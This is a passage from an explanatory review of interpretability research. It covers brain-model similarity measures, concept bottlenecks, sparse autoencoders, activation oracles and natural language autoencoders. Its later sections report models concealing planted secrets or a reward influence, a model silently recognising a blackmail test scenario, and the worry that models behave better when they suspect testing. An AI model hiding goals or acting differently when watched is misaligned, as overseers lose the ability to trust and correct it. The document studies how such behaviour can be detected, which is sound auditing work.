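Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did without the shared pictures. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. Most of each person's photographs were unique to that person, and the researchers learned the mappings from these alone:

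1. For each person separately, train an encoder that reduces about 85,000 voxels to 128 numbers. The encoder gives more weight to voxels that respond consistently, and it learns to produce similar outputs when the person sees the same photograph again.
2. For each pair of people, use mini-vec2vec to find a rotation from the shapes of the two sets of responses.
3. Because the result depends on the random starting point, produce ten candidate rotations per pair. Keep the combination that is most consistent, so that going from person 1 to person 2 to person 3 gives nearly the same result as going straight from 1 to 3.
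4. Combine these into a single rotation per person that leads into one shared space.

The researchers tested the translation on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used in training. They translated one person's response to a photograph into another person's space, then ranked the second person's 515 responses by similarity to the translated response.

| Method | Correct photograph ranked first | Average rank of correct photograph |
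|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.2% | 258 |
| Compressed voxels, no alignment | 0.7% | 189 |
| Best vision model as a common space | 48% | 5.5 |
| Unpaired rotations between two people | 78% | 2.7 |
| Unpaired rotations into one shared space | 82% | 2.1 |
| Rotations fitted to paired responses | 88% | 1.7 |

The researchers shuffled the photographs' identities 10,000 times, and no shuffle did as well as the real data. Accuracy in the shared space stayed between 80% and 85% whichever person's results were left out. The shared space also helped to predict another person's voxels, with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 for predictions from that person's own responses.

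This is strong evidence that the encoded responses have similar shapes in different people. Some of the similarity may come from the encoders, which all had the same design and training objective, and the researchers say they have not yet separated the encoders' effect from the brains'. The shapes are also far from identical, since people's tables of distances correlated at only 0.63. The rotations fitted to paired responses gave the same figure because a rotation can't change the distances.

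Networks matched the brains less closely than the brains matched one another. Even when fitted on paired data, a map close to a rotation identified only 29% of photographs for the best of four networks, and ridge regression identified 51%. The researchers tested only the networks' final layers, so earlier layers might do better.

### Disagreements between measures

Across one collection of models, *Contravariance Theory* reports correlations of 0.73 between regression and RSA scores, 0.67 between regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. Measures that agree this much can separate good models from bad ones and still disagree about which of two good models is better. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found this pattern in audio models, where three measures ranked 27 representations similarly but agreed much less without the controls.

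Such disagreements can change the conclusion of a line of research. As *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* recounts, Brain-Scores rise with a model's accuracy at classifying images before levelling off, which suggests that more accurate models are more like brains. But one study using RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well.

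When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used a language model's space as the common space for all eight people, the tables of distances correlated at 0.76, higher than with their own method, but only 35% of photographs were identified correctly.

The measures may disagree because they test different things. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains that a high regression score means one system has the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means both organise information in the same way. It recommends reporting several measures instead of ranking models by a single one.

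### Too many good models

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. In most brain regions, several models with different architectures and training were effectively tied for the best match to the recordings.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) advocates a test that a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. Measured by regression scores, Höfling and colleagues' best models already reached or exceeded this level in almost every brain region. But the level is set by using one person's noisy recordings to predict another's, so exceeding it doesn't mean that a model resembles a brain more closely than another human brain does. Averaging the other nine people's recordings reduces the noise and sets a considerably higher standard.

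Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They measured how well activity in one region of a person's brain matched every region of another person's brain. For example, one person's primary visual cortex (V1), which handles early visual processing, should match another person's V1 best and more advanced regions less well. These patterns were stable from person to person, but no model reproduced them as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA video models, which had the highest overall scores, did poorly on this test for most regions.

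High scores may also reflect regularities in the pictures. Suppose half the photographs in an experiment show animals, and grass appears in 90% of these but only 10% of the others. A network that detects only grass would then correlate at 0.8 with a neuron that responds only to animals. Testing on new photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and models may share a general-purpose description of natural images but use it differently. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment on which visual features drive these predictions. They concluded that accurate predictions of one visual area are not a good measure of alignment with it. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a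 case where the most predictive models contradicted key properties of the brain circuit they were supposed to explain.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed that a network's organisation can change without affecting its similarity scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an added objective that made units specialise in particular digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

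| Measure of similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Fit after rotation (Procrustes) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| How units group by the pictures they respond to | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The networks also behaved differently on heavily blurred digits, which were outside their training data. The ordinary ones were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%. Someone who relied only on the first three measures would have concluded that the two kinds of network worked the same way.

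### Other animals as the standard

Researchers usually respond to flexible regressions by allowing only stricter maps, such as matching each unit in the model to one neuron. But there may be no one-to-one match even between two people's neurons, because the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models with brains, in both directions, using the same class of functions needed to map between real animals. This inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. It gives researchers a principled way to choose how flexible a map should be, at least for systems that have a population of natural examples.

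To find the right functions, Thobani and colleagues also tested whether each kind of map could tell brain areas apart. For each set of responses, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and b its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score falls if the map is too flexible, because different areas then look alike, which lowers b. It also falls if the map is too strict, because even the same area then looks different in two animals, which raises a.

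They first tried this on networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve f, called an activation function. The weighted sums in two networks were almost linearly related, but the outputs of f were much less so. The best map therefore undid the curve, applied a linear map, and restored the curve:

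ŷ = f(W f⁻¹(h) + b)

This predicted responses and distinguished layers better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses predicted hardly any better and was worse at distinguishing layers.

An approximate version of the same map worked best on recordings from 31 mice. On human fMRI responses to 1,000 pictures, it did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the curve. There were also too few pictures to test a more flexible map, so the right class of map for human brains is still uncertain.

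Mapping in both directions made it much easier to tell the models apart. In the human data, the models predicted brain responses about equally well, but brain responses better predicted the networks trained so that units with similar responses lie close together, as neurons in the visual cortex tend to. Predicting a model from the brain can also reveal features that the model has and the brain lacks, like x and y in the earlier example. But a feature may seem to be missing from the brain only because the recordings left out the neurons that carry it, a limitation that Thobani and colleagues plan to study.

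### Training models on human judgments

Researchers also compare models with people's judgments instead of their brain activity. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used an existing set of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. For each answer, a person saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out, leaving the two that seemed most alike.

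The researchers first adjusted a large vision model's vectors with a linear map and an offset, x′ = Wx + b. The model's similarity for pictures i and j is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = x′ᵢ · x′ⱼ, and the probability that it picks a and b as the most similar pair is

exp(Sₐᵦ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

where i, j and k are the three pictures, and a and b are two of them. Training made these probabilities match the human answers, including how uncertain people were. The adjusted model agreed with people 61.7% of the time, compared with an estimated maximum of 66.7% and a chance level of 33.3%. It then labelled ten million new sets of three pictures, which the researchers used to train other vision models.

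They tested the results on new human judgments of three kinds:

| Comparison | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Subtle differences within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two pictures of one class, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models can exceed the agreement among people because the test compares them with the majority's answer, which is more stable than any one person's. The largest improvement was for broad categories. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, but after training it placed them near other animals. The training also helped with tasks unrelated to similarity judgments. In 32 of 40 tests, the models became better at recognising a class of pictures from one labelled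 example.

This shows that researchers can give a network more of the structure of human categories, but it doesn't show which internal variable stands for which category. Like RSA, the odd-one-out answers can't determine the axes, because rotations don't affect dot products. The judgments also lack context. Someone might group a mouse with an elephant when thinking about biology and with a pebble when packing a box. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that similarity judgments may vary between cultures and that copying human errors may be undesirable.

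### From neural responses to concepts

*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations*, a 2024 review on the forum LessWrong, considers whether similarity between brains and AI models might make ontology identification easier. It reports wide disagreement about how to measure and interpret this similarity.

There is some evidence that the similarity extends to individual dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that dimensions that recur across many networks tend to be the most similar to human brain activity. This held even when the researchers matched dimensions one to one, without the reweighting allowed in regression. That supports the natural abstraction hypothesis better than a high overall score does, but a dimension that many systems share need not correspond to a concept that people have a word for. RSA and CKA don't show which concepts are shared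 either. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), both gave their highest scores to comparisons between higher visual areas and the middle-to-deep layers of one network, but neither identified which kinds of conceptual change, such as a change from inanimate to animate, the two systems had in common.

People use the concept of a diamond to reason about diamonds they can't see, to follow instructions and to decide what to protect, as well as to recognize diamonds in pictures. Geiger and colleagues describe a common philosophical view that what an internal state represents depends on its effects as well as its causes. Encoding models and RSA measure what a brain region responds to, but they don't test how the rest of the brain uses the response. Researchers can change a network's activations and observe the effects, but they can rarely do this as precisely in a person's brain.

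Even a perfect map to a human brain could give the wrong answer about the vault. If researchers trained a map from the predictor's activations to the brain activity of a guard watching the camera, an accurate map would be another human simulator, because it would reproduce the guard's false beliefs along with the true ones.

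## Can a model's internal variables be matched to named human concepts?

Similarity scores compare whole systems, so they don't show which internal variable, if any, corresponds to "diamond" or "striped". Some researchers start with a list of human concepts and look for each one in a trained model, or train a model to use them. Others use an algorithm to find features, then try to name them.

### Concept activation vectors

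Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described interpretation as a function from a model's activations to human concepts, which is a kind of translation map. Their method handles one concept at a time. To find "striped" in an image classifier, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

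So far this is a linear probe. Kim and colleagues added a test of whether the network's output depends on the concept. Let s(h) be the network's score for "zebra" when the activation is h. The slope of the score in the direction of the concept is

∇s(h) · v

The concept's score for the class is the share of zebra pictures for which this slope is positive. Training on even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the researchers typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this check.

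To test the scores, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with captions, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy to see how much it had relied on the pictures. The concept scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty people tried to identify the more important concept from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

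The examples used to train the vector still determine what it means. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked first. In System B, a "diamond present" vector trained on days without tampering would point along z (picture shows a diamond), and the slope test would confirm that the output depends on it. The method also assumes that concepts are linear. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues) gives conditions under which n linear concepts are identifiable from n + 2 datasets.

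### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has to make its predictions through human concepts. In the version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) presented in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, one network turns a picture into a short list of concept values, and a second turns that list into the final answer. People label the concepts in the training data. The researchers can train the two networks independently, train the second on the first one's outputs (sequential training), or train both at once (joint training) to minimise

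error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

They tested this on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The answer for each X-ray is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts include bone spurs. The photographs cover 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
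| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

A bottleneck also lets a user correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when λ was very small, replacing the joint model's concept values with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. The second network had evidently learned to use values that meant something other than their labels.

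The low error on bird concepts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows had black wings, for example, they labelled all crows as having black wings. A network could therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, when it was meant to infer the species from the attributes.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports current figures for the bird task, using a different setup. A standard bottleneck gets 95.2% of concepts and 67.5% of species right, and Park's version gets 96.1% and 72.4%. The improvement comes from a hidden class that explains why concepts occur together, much like one of Wentworth and Lorell's mediators. For example, suppose half the people in a set of photographs are dressed up. They wear earrings and a necklace with probability 0.9 each,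 and the others wear each with probability 0.1. Within each group, the two are independent. If a user confirms that a person is wearing earrings, the probability that the person is dressed up rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

### Extra information in the bottleneck

A concept value can be accurate and still carry information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bottleneck outputs the probability that the vault's camera is dusty, and the camera is never dusty. The value is 0.10 when the diamond is present and 0.12 when it is gone. Both values count as "not dusty", so the concept is always correct, but a cut-off at 0.11 distinguishes the two cases.

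In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The true concept values were always "no", so they could support only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. It could do this because the probabilities reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which gives some information about which digit it is.

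The first network had never trained on the odd-or-even task, so separate training does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding unlabelled variables to absorb the extra information and removing correlations between concepts, but neither prevented leakage. Passing on only yes-or-no values removes the most obvious source of leakage but usually lowers accuracy, and enough yes-or-no variables can still reveal a lot about the input.

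*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with mutual information. If C is a concept's true value, Ĉ the model's value and T the answer, the variable leaks when

I(Ĉ; T) > I(C; T)

In the dust example, if the diamond is present half the time, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for an energy-based one, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's score is less impressive than it looks, because that model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

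Some researchers now defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that no practical list of concepts is complete, so a strict bottleneck discards information the task requires. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict model identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled variables identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. Training penalised the second model for wrong answers after the true concepts had replaced its predicted ones, which encouraged it to keep using the named concepts. On average, this model's five most important variables for each species included 4.3 of the strict model's top five, about the same overlap as between two strict models.

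This is a good argument for building classifiers that way, but it is less reassuring for translation, because about 26 percentage points of accuracy come through variables nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same concepts explains no more and is much less accurate.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A bottleneck can also give correct answers through concepts that mean the wrong thing, without any leakage. This is a reasoning shortcut, and it can arise when people label the answers but not the concepts. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, a fixed rule adds them, and training checks only the sum. Every training pair consists of one even digit (2 or 4) and one odd digit (3 or 5). The network could read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower:

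| Digits shown | Correct sum | Network's reading | Network's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| 4 and 3 | 7 | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 and 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 4 (not in training) | 6 | 3 and 5 | 8 |

The network gets every training sum right while misreading every digit. This is possible because the four sums leave one number free. If the network reads 2 as m, it must read 3 as 5 − m, 4 as m + 2 and 5 as 7 − m. Any m from 0 to 5 keeps all the readings between 0 and 9, so six sets of readings fit the training data and only one is correct. More pairs of one even and one odd digit would not identify the correct one, but a single pair of even digits would, as would one label saying that a picture shows a 2.

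### Finding features first

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, and a person or a language model then has to label each one from the inputs that activate it most. A second model may use the label to predict which other inputs will activate the feature.

Both steps favour a feature's ordinary meaning over its exact one. Suppose System B has a feature for z in the vault where someone tampers on one day in a hundred, and the labeller sees ten examples that activate it. There is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of them involves tampering, in which case the labeller would probably write "diamond present". That label would predict the feature correctly 99% of the time.

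The size of the dictionary also affects which features there are to name. When the dictionary for System B has room for a third feature, training adds one for "tampered camera showing a diamond", as calculated earlier. The old tampering feature then stops responding in that state, so its label becomes wrong even though System B has not changed.

Real autoencoders behave in similar ways. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and that a second autoencoder can split features further. The second autoencoder divided a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". The features also depend on the random values an autoencoder starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*,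 trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with different starting values shared only 30% of their features.

A well-labelled feature may also have little effect on the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how the language model GPT-2 predicts which of two people receives an object. Some features responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7 (both measured in logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities). But when fifteen such features were removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, and the most selective ones tended to have the weakest effects. GPT-2 is tiny by current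 standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

These results make it hard to argue that an autoencoder recovers a model's one true list of concepts. The debate in 2026 is more about whether the features are useful anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research lower priority in 2025, after ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests on unfamiliar data better than autoencoder features did. Munigety treats features as candidates that need a causal test. Espinosa Zarlenga is more favourable, citing work in which changing a feature produced a targeted change in a language model's behaviour. Instability is less of a problem for changing behaviour, since a feature can be useful even if another training run would have produced a different one. But it is a serious problem for concluding that a concept is absent because no feature has its name.

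### When does a variable deserve a concept's name?

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a causal answer. Imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which controls one fact about the world, and a display of the machine's variables. If the person can work out which variable goes with which knob, the knob's name can be transferred to the variable. Formally, each machine variable Mⱼ that is supposed to be interpretable must satisfy

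Mⱼ = μⱼ(G₍π₍ⱼ₎₎, Nⱼ)

where π(j) picks out one interpretable fact G, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is independent noise. There are two conditions:

- Mⱼ must stay the same when someone changes any other fact and holds its own fixed.
- As the fact increases, the average value of Mⱼ must always rise or always fall.

In System B, z fails the first condition as a variable for "diamond present", because turning the tampering knob changes it. The digit shortcut passes the first condition, since each reading depends only on its own digit. It fails the second because the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the reading falls, rises and falls again as the digit increases. A variable that is 1 when the diamond is gone and 0 when it is present passes both conditions, but the person would notice that it moves the opposite way from the knob.

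Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables don't leak if the facts can be changed independently. They also extend the definition to groups of variables, such as two coordinates that together give a position, and to facts that affect each other. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a change in the variable called "temperature" should come with a matching change in the variable for colour.

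The definition is stricter than concept accuracy and explains why accuracy isn't enough. But applying it requires someone who can vary the underlying factors. For groups of variables, the relationship must also be simple enough for a person to follow, which only user studies can establish. The result also depends on whose concepts serve as the standard. Marconato and colleagues allow the model's variables to be compared with the concepts a person forms from the same observation. If that person is a guard who trusts the camera, "diamond present" is z, and a human simulator would count as perfectly aligned.

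### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Some of a model's concepts may have no human name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks the most promising. The researchers compared activations along the chosen continuation, h⁺, with activations along a rejected one, h⁻. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

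v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻

at every step, or the reverse for plans that avoid something.

To test whether a vector represented a concept that could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest. It kept only vectors that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games. All the activations came from AlphaZero's network, so the novelty test shows that a pattern is unusual in human play, but it does not show that no human has the concept.

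Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the concepts and 24 of 52 afterwards, with 12 puzzles per stage for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and in one puzzle it led to a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles at first and two of four later. Another grandmaster apparently did not learn a concept about valuing space over material, finding AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missing it in a later one.

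The results suggest that people can learn a machine's concepts from examples without having words for them. But the study had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, and the later puzzles may have been easier. It also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which a player might choose for different reasons. The study did include a comparison for the student network, which learned more from concept examples than from random positions.

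### New words for model concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes giving such concepts names. People coin words for things they need to refer to often, and the same could work between people and models. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new word to a language model and trains only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it as input. The training examples show the concept. When users put the new words in prompts, the words controlled flattery, the length of answers and whether answers were wrong.

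The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. They tested the definitions by putting them in the prompt in place of the words and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed by using what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. A definition can therefore pass the test and still mislead a human reader. The experiments show that people can teach a model a new word for a familiar concept, such as flattery or length, but not that a new word can teach people a concept they lack, as the chess puzzles may have done.

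## Can a model's activations be turned into sentences?

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce numbers that someone still has to put into words. Some researchers instead train a language model to take activations as input and write about them in ordinary sentences. One such model, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations and learns mainly from questions with known answers. Another, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation without being given a question. It learns to describe the activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it from the description.

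### Activation oracles

Earlier researchers had trained models to answer questions about activations on narrow topics. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to train one that could answer any question. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads, called the target. The oracle's prompt names the layer the activations came from, gives one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation rᵢ at each placeholder to

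rᵢ + ‖rᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where vᵢ is the target's activation. The added vector has the direction of the target's activation and the length of the oracle's. The remaining layers process the result like any other input.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about an instruction given to the target. For example, if the instruction was to talk like a pirate, the oracle might have to describe the assistant's tone.
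- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Predicting up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This needs no labels, so any text will do.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the models that Cywiński and colleagues had built with planted secrets. The oracles, which had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a task with encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In another test, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt, and it could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Across four tasks, the best oracles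 matched or beat every earlier method that reads internals, and on three of them they also matched or beat the best method of any kind.

The secret-word result is good evidence that oracles do more than reconstruct the conversation, because the word doesn't appear in it. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the same answer for all twenty words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

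### Overconfidence and blind spots

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time is useful only if people can tell which of its answers are right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) asked four oracles to name the secret word and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

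| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.56 |

Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared was a much better guide to whether an answer was right.

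Scoring each of the twenty candidate words directly raised accuracy further. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct word. The oracles had therefore extracted more information than their answers showed. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates to score.

An oracle can also learn to leave information out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hint at one of five secret words, then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. Among models trained only on the word game, oracles trained on a model with the same secret identified it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. Bersia and Gaintseva had expected each oracle to specialize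 in its own model's secret.

A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations. Undoing training's changes to a block of middle layers made the oracle more likely to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore it because it was present throughout training and seldom helped to answer a question, but Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that a concept is absent from a model just because the oracle doesn't mention it.

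### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles have the same difficulty as the reporters in the SmartVault: researchers can write training questions only where they know the answers. A team at Anthropic avoids this by scoring a description without knowing what it should say. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. One becomes the activation verbalizer, V, which receives an activation h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z. The other becomes the reconstructor, R, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and outputs a vector R(z). Training minimises the average of

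‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations, all rescaled to length one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

A verbalizer can have a high FVE and still omit something important. In the version of the vault where tampering happens on one day in a hundred, System B's tampering variable has a variance of 0.0099 and its picture variable has a variance of 0.25, ignoring the rescaling. A verbalizer that reported the picture but never mentioned tampering would have an FVE of 1 − 0.0099/0.2599, or about 0.96.

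Copies of the target model wrote nonsense when given activations as input without further training, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries. To make these, they cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

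The two models were then trained together. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded descriptions leading to good reconstructions. A penalty also helped keep the descriptions readable. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as the FVE rose.

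The method takes a lot of compute. Joint training for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Editing a description to change the output

Because the reconstructor turns words back into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

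h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

and α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, though, and some lines came out odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that "reward" became "penalty", the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect. The edit did not ask for odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description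 captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Finding the cause of strange behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to suggest explanations they could check in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One reply was in Russian, to a message that mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

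The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is one of the most convincing results because the confirming evidence came from the training data rather than from the verbalizer.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features contribute to an output, supported this account.

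### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Researchers can spot this recognition when the model mentions the test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. It declined, and in one transcript it expressed no suspicion that it was being tested. But the verbalizer's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

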